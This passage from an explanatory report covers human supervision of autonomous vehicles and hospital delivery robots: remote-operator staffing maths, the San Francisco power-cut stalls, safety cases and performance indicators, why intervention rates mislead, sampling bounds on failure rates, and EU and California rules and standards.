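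If the number of requests per car doubles, the work requires 100 operators. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but the cars would make 12,000 if they all kept moving. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off when about 2,100 cars are moving and making four requests an hour each. The other 900 are stopped, and each request takes more than six minutes to resolve instead of 30 seconds.

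The team becomes overloaded at 2.8 requests per car per hour, only 40% above the assumed normal rate. More careful answers can also overload it. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the extra test images made people take 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 to decide that a target was absent, about 70% longer. If operators slowed down as much, the original rate of 2 requests per car per hour would keep 84 of them busy. A company that introduces seeded tests should therefore measure their effect on response times before deciding how many people to put on each shift.

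### The San Francisco power cut

The calculation so far assumes that requests from different cars are independent. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark at the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an operator to confirm that this is safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

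A local event like this can delay cars in other cities if they share the same operators. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 cars each make 20 requests an hour because they keep reaching dark traffic signals, while the other 2,500 make the usual 2. The total is 15,000 requests an hour, enough work for 125 operators.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but this figure doesn't show how often they got stuck. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled while waiting for confirmation, calling the number a trade secret. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles.

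CBS News also says that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account. If it is true, more operators would not have helped the disconnected cars, which needed a safe way to get out of the road by themselves. Operators may also need to deal with several cars as a group. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to move one car before another could leave.

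Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars make these decisions safely without it. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup operators would preserve the check if they could start quickly and the network still worked.

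### Delivery robots and small teams

Remote operators can give bad instructions to delivery robots as well as to cars. Coco partly blamed a remote operator's choice of route when one of its robots crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, but its explanation doesn't establish whether the operator could see the glass on the screen. If other operators choose the same route when shown the recording in a seeded test, the camera view or the display is probably at fault, and retraining one person won't fix it.

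Such tests should ask operators to choose a route as well as answer questions. Reviewers can mark the safe parts of the floor in advance and count any route that leaves them as a wrongful permission. A hospital's test should include glass doors, trailing drip lines and wheelchair footrests, which are easy to miss on a small screen.

A hospital also can't copy the staffing ratio of a large car fleet. With one operator for 43 robots, it would match Waymo's ratio. Under the same assumptions of 2 requests per robot an hour and 30 seconds per request, the operator would be busy about 70% of the time, much like Waymo's team. But nobody else could answer while she was busy, so about two-thirds of requests would have to wait. The average wait would be nearly a minute if some requests took much longer than others. With a second operator, fewer than one in five requests would have to wait, and the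 second person could also cover breaks.

Even two operators might not cope with a broken lift or a fire alarm. If all 43 robots asked for help at once, one operator would need more than 21 minutes to answer them, and two would need almost 11. The robots' software should send the most urgent requests first, such as one from a robot blocking a fire door, and let an operator give one order to several robots.

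The hospital should rehearse this at a quiet time with simulated requests, starting at the normal rate and doubling it until the operators can no longer clear the queue. It should track wrongful permissions throughout, because operators may keep the queue short by looking less carefully. If wrongful permissions start to rise at 60 requests an hour, the hospital should plan its shifts around a lower rate than that, even if the operators can answer 100.

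## Turning reviews, ratings and interventions into safety evidence

The hospital wanted to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its delivery robot's encounters were unacceptable. The first reviews gave an estimate of 3.2 in 1,000, so the robot failed and the engineers changed its policy. The hospital needs a safety case for the new version before using it on the wards, and much of the evidence will again come from people.

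### From verdicts to a claim

The claim "the robot is safe enough to deliver meals on these wards" is too broad to test directly, so the safety case breaks it into narrower claims, each with its own argument and evidence.

The evidence for the claim about unacceptable encounters is a set of reviewers' verdicts. Anyone using those verdicts to support the claim has to justify four assumptions: that the recordings were a random sample of all encounters, that reviewers notice most of the bad ones, that the written criteria cover the harms the hospital cares about, and that next month's encounters will resemble last month's. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own. For example, if every recording came from the night shift, even six thousand correct verdicts would be weak evidence about visiting hours.

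Other claims need different human evidence:

| Claim | Human evidence | Weak point in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 is unacceptable | Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample | Reviewers may miss bad encounters |
| Wheelchair users accept the robot | Ratings from wheelchair users who met it | Volunteers may be unusually tolerant |
| Operators rarely give an unsafe permission | Seeded tests with known answers | Tests may be easier than real requests |
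| The robot is safe without a safety operator | Reviews and replays of the times an operator stopped it | A replay has to guess how people would have moved |

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to describe their safety case to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department deleted the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers must keep refining the document as the system changes. The department also requires a description of how the evidence supports the case, rather than all of the evidence, which may be long and highly technical.

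A description of the reviews is practical for a regulator, but nobody can recount the verdicts from it. A hospital buying a robot should find out from the supplier how many recordings reviewers watched, how the supplier chose them, how many they judged unacceptable, and what share of known failures they noticed.

### When a claim lapses

Evidence that supports a safety claim now may not support it months later. Safety engineers deal with this by attaching a safety performance indicator (SPI) to the claim, which is a measurement with a threshold. The claim holds only while the measurement stays within the threshold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes SPIs from ordinary performance figures, such as how smoothly a car corners, which affects passenger comfort but may have little to do with how often the car crashes.

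Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 random encounters a month, which takes about 8 hours, and suspends its claim if 3 or more are unacceptable. If reviewers miss nothing, a robot at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would trigger a suspension in about 8% of months. A robot that had slipped back to 3.2 in 1,000 would trigger one in 62% of months, with an 86% chance of being caught within two months. A threshold of 1 would catch the decline sooner, but it would also suspend the claim in 63% of months for the robot at the limit.

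Some changes should suspend the claim without waiting for any count. A new policy, a higher speed limit or a move to a children's ward means the old recordings no longer represent the robot's job. A change of reviewers matters too, because the new ones may miss more.

When a claim lapses, the hospital must stop relying on it, but doesn't have to conclude that the robot is dangerous. It could lower the robot's speed or bring back a safety operator until it has new evidence. It should choose these responses in advance. Otherwise, staff who would have to push the meal trolleys themselves may be tempted to explain away the third bad encounter.

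### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a standard for building and evaluating the safety case of a vehicle that can drive itself. The case must cover the vehicle and anything else its safety depends on, such as infrastructure and support services. The detailed checklists are for road vehicles, but UL expects many of them to apply to other ground vehicles.

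Human review can supply some of this evidence. The standard covers interactions with people who aren't operating the vehicle, so reviewers' verdicts on how a robot treated passers-by are directly relevant. Reviews after launch can also test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

But UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle normally operates without human supervision. It covers whether the vehicle hands over control properly, but not how well a person monitors it or takes over. A company could therefore follow the standard and still not know how often its safety operators press stop too late. If the hospital's safety case depends on such people, it needs separate evidence of how well they perform.

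ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The robot that labelled a walking frame as furniture is an example, because its camera and computer worked but its policy couldn't handle the input. In the standard's terms, the patient standing behind the frame was a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes such a weakness.

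The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers should reduce the risk from known hazards and gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Reviewing flagged events helps with both, because each new kind of failure a reviewer finds becomes a known hazard that engineers can fix and test. The random audit gives an idea of how much the triggers still miss, but it can't measure hazards that have not yet occurred.

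### Why intervention rates mislead

An intervention rate is the number of interventions per mile, hour or encounter. It is easy to calculate, but it depends on the operator as well as the robot, so a falling rate does not necessarily mean the robot has improved.

Suppose two safety operators each follow the same robot through 10,000 encounters. In each set, 20 encounters would be unacceptable if nobody stepped in.

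| | Cautious operator | Relaxed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Times the operator stopped the robot | 200 | 15 |
| Stops that prevented a bad encounter | 20 | 12 |
| Bad encounters the operator didn't prevent | 0 | 8 |
| Stops per 1,000 encounters | 20 | 1.5 |

Judged by its intervention rate, the robot seems 13 times better with the operator who let eight bad encounters happen.

The intervention rate also depends on the route. Suppose operators stop a robot once per 1,000 encounters in quiet corridors and 10 times per 1,000 in busy ones. If 90% of its encounters are in quiet corridors, its overall rate is 1.9 per 1,000. If they are split equally between the two, the rate rises to 5.5, even though the robot hasn't changed. Company rules can also change the rate. If managers tell operators to take over near every ambulance entrance, the rate goes up while the danger probably goes down. Rewarding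 a low rate creates a worse problem, because operators may then hesitate to press stop.

The best-known example of this measure comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode. People often compared companies by the miles driven between disengagements. According to the California DMV, the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". Waymo's own replays support this view, since more than 99.9% of its operators' takeovers led to no simulated contact.

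California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report data including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and must give more information about collisions. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

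A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stopped the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This keeps companies from looking worse when their drivers are careful, but someone still has to decide why the driver took over. On a narrow reading, a car that works as designed but misjudges a cyclist hasn't malfunctioned, although ISO 21448 addresses this kind of danger. If the driver steers away gently and nobody crashes, the event might not appear in any of the new figures.

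The department's list of new measures also omits how often cars request help from remote assistants, which seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey. In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) argues that this secrecy raises doubts about how autonomous the cars are, though he accepts that remote operators may be an important backup. Even if the companies published the number, it would be a poor safety score, because a car that often requests help may be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain.

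Interventions are more useful as events to review than as a rate. If the hospital wants to claim that the robot is safe without a safety operator, it should count every stop that prevented a bad encounter as a failure of the robot, even though nobody was hurt. It should then add the bad encounters that the operator didn't prevent. For the two operators in the table, this gives 20 + 0 and 12 + 8, so the robot gets the same result with either operator. The list of stops won't include the eight encounters that the second operator didn't prevent, which is another reason to keep auditing at random.

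### The second hospital sample

After the fix, the hospital draws 6,000 encounters at random from all the new version's encounters, including those no trigger flagged. Reviewers spend 50 hours watching the recordings and find no unacceptable encounters.

As with a perfect score on the operators' seeded tests, the true rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.5 in 1,000, a sample of this size would have about a 5% chance of containing no events, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.5 in 1,000. For any sample of n encounters with no events, the bound is roughly 3 / n.

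This assumes that reviewers notice every bad encounter. If they notice only a share s, the sample is in effect smaller, and the bound becomes:

3 / (n × s)

| Share of bad encounters that reviewers notice | 95% upper bound per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

At 80%, the robot still passes comfortably. At 50%, the bound reaches the hospital's limit of 1, so the same empty sample no longer shows that the rate is below the limit.

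The hospital can estimate the share of failures that reviewers notice by hiding known failures among the recordings. If reviewers notice 80 out of 100, the true share could plausibly be as low as 71%, which would raise the bound to 0.70. But somebody has already noticed the known failures, so they may be easier to spot than the rest. The hidden recordings should therefore include failures that the hospital learned of only through complaints, and some that staff staged with a foam figure.

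Comparing two reviewers can also help estimate how many failures each one misses. In the earlier comparison of 200 events, A marked 38 as unacceptable, and B marked 20 of those 38. If all the marked events were real failures and the reviewers missed events independently, B catches about 53% of failures. With B as the only reviewer, the upper bound would then be 0.95 in 1,000. B's true share would be higher if some of A's 38 events were false alarms. However, people tend to overlook the same things, and if these two did, it could be below 50%.

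Even a robot with a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000, half the permitted level, can easily fail this test, because it has only a 5% chance of producing a sample of 6,000 with no bad encounters. The hospital could allow one bad encounter, since the bound would then be 0.79 in 1,000 with perfect reviewers and 0.99 with reviewers who notice 80% of bad encounters. With two, the bound would be 1.05 even with perfect reviewers. The hospital should choose the pass mark before anyone watches the recordings.

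The hospital must also report every sample it draws. If reviewers notice half of the bad encounters and the robot is exactly at the limit, they have a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 6,000. If the hospital drew ten such samples, there would be a 40% chance that reviewers would find no bad encounters in at least one of them.

The claim that the fix helped is easier to support. At the old rate, the same reviewers would have found about 19 unacceptable encounters in 6,000. Finding none is strong evidence of improvement even if they miss half of them, as long as they missed a similar share the first time and conditions on the wards haven't become much easier.

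### Why a good rating can't offset a hazard

Suppose 10,000 people meet a robot and give it an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. If the robot had hit three of them, and each had given it a 1 instead of a 4.4, the average would have fallen by only 0.001. A friendlier voice that raised everyone's rating by 0.1 would offset the drop in the average from hitting nearly 300 people. A hospital that chose the robot's policy by average rating could make that trade by accident, though no hospital would accept it knowingly.

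Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard for deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough. A net risk figure can improve because passengers are safer, even if the cars put pedestrians in more danger. The pedestrians don't get the benefit that supposedly compensates for their risk.

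The hospital should therefore set separate limits and require the robot to meet all of them. These are invented examples:

| What the hospital limits | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that cause an injury or plausibly could have (severity 3 or 4) | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Braking tests, staged trials and a review of every reported contact |
| Unacceptable encounters of any kind | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Random sample of recordings |
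| Social acceptance | Median rating of at least 4 in each group of visitors and staff | Ratings from people who met the robot |

Human review alone can't show that the robot meets the first limit. Even perfect reviewers would have to watch 300,000 encounters without seeing a dangerous one, which would take 2,500 hours. But review can provide evidence that the robot exceeds the limit. If the robot met it, a sample of 6,000 encounters would have only about a 6% chance of containing any dangerous ones, so finding one should prompt an immediate investigation.

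Some encounters belong in more than one row. For example, a robot that rushes up behind a patient on crutches is both rude and dangerous. The response should depend on which limit the robot breaks. A serious hazard may justify stopping it the same day. If nurses give it a low rating, the engineers might have a month to improve how it behaves at doorways, and they should do so even if its braking is excellent.

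### Supervision under EU law

As of late 2026, the law is more specific about what a supervisor must be able to do than about how well they must do it. In the European Union, a hospital delivery robot would normally count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

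The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without constant help from an operator. Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function", which lets a supervisor receive information and alerts and give a few orders remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but the machine must be unable to operate when the function is inactive.

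The supervisor must get "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The link may allow the supervisor only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Choosing a route for a robot that asks which way to go round an obstacle isn't obviously one of these orders, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer how it interprets the rule.

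The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself while following a remote order. A robot that has detected a patient should therefore stay put even if the operator tells it to go. The rule gives less protection when the robot can't tell whether a patient is there and asks for help.

These provisions set no maximum response time or error rate for the supervisor. A hospital could still use seeded tests to check whether the supervisor's view is complete and accurate, for example by hiding a trailing drip line in the scene. For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must, where appropriate, describe the testing and validation processes, so the manufacturer could include the seeded test results in that file.

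Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding about oversight, requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. Seeded tests measure several of these abilities, but the article sets no passing score for overseers.

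The European Union postponed these requirements in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 14 is not among the articles that still apply to such products. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

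EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers can die when AI meant to protect them fails. The amendment does require a consistent level of protection, but its effect will depend largely on how the Commission writes the new rules. Until those rules apply, a delivery robot will need a supervisory function but won't have to meet Article 14 as machinery.

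The hospital's reception robot, however, would probably count as high-risk if its software infers visitors' emotions from their faces, because the list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition. Article 14 would then apply from December 2027, and the hospital would have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

### California's remote operators

California's rules cover self-driving vehicles on public roads, not hospital robots. They set licensing qualifications for remote operators and permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV also requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*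 dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026.

These time limits measure performance only towards the emergency services. They don't measure whether an assistant answers a car's question correctly, and the failure in the Austin school-bus incident was a wrong answer.

Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a light vehicle in each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. Even if nothing went wrong in 50,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate would be about one every 17,000 miles. The mileage is therefore only a minimum, and companies still have to show in the safety case that the car is safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which are unchanged according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

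### Standards for service robots and humanoids

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots. UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. Both mainly concern hazards from the robot itself, and neither appears to set a minimum level of performance for the people who supervise it. A certificate is therefore useful evidence about the robot but not about the hospital's operators.

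IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright by itself, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. If a safety operator cuts a humanoid's power, it may fall on the patient the operator is trying to protect. A humanoid therefore needs a tested way to stop safely, such as sitting down, and the operator needs to know how long that takes.

ISO 25785-1 will address robots that need active control to stay balanced, but ISO still lists it as a committee draft. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a company involved in the work, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A supplier who offers a hospital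 a humanoid "designed to ISO 25785-1" is therefore relying on an unfinished standard that will not cover areas open to the public.

The rules differ in what they require of the people involved:

| Law or standard | Requirement for human supervision | Measured human performance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A responsible supervisor and an active remote link, without continuous watching | None in the supervision provisions |
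| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | No pass mark |
| California's vehicle rules | A safety driver in the first testing phase; qualifications and training for remote staff | Response times for emergency services |
| UL 4600 | None, because it assumes unsupervised operation | Outside its scope |
| ISO 13482 and UL 3300 | Mainly concern the robot | Apparently none |
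| ISO 25785-1 | Not settled, because it is still a draft | Not settled |

A hospital can demand more in its purchase contract. It could require the supplier's remote operators to take 300 seeded tests, drawn from its own wards, in which the robot should wait, and never wrongly give the robot permission to proceed. The contract could also require operators to answer 99% of real requests within 30 seconds of the robot sending them, and let the hospital repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the operators' screens or moves the work to another team.
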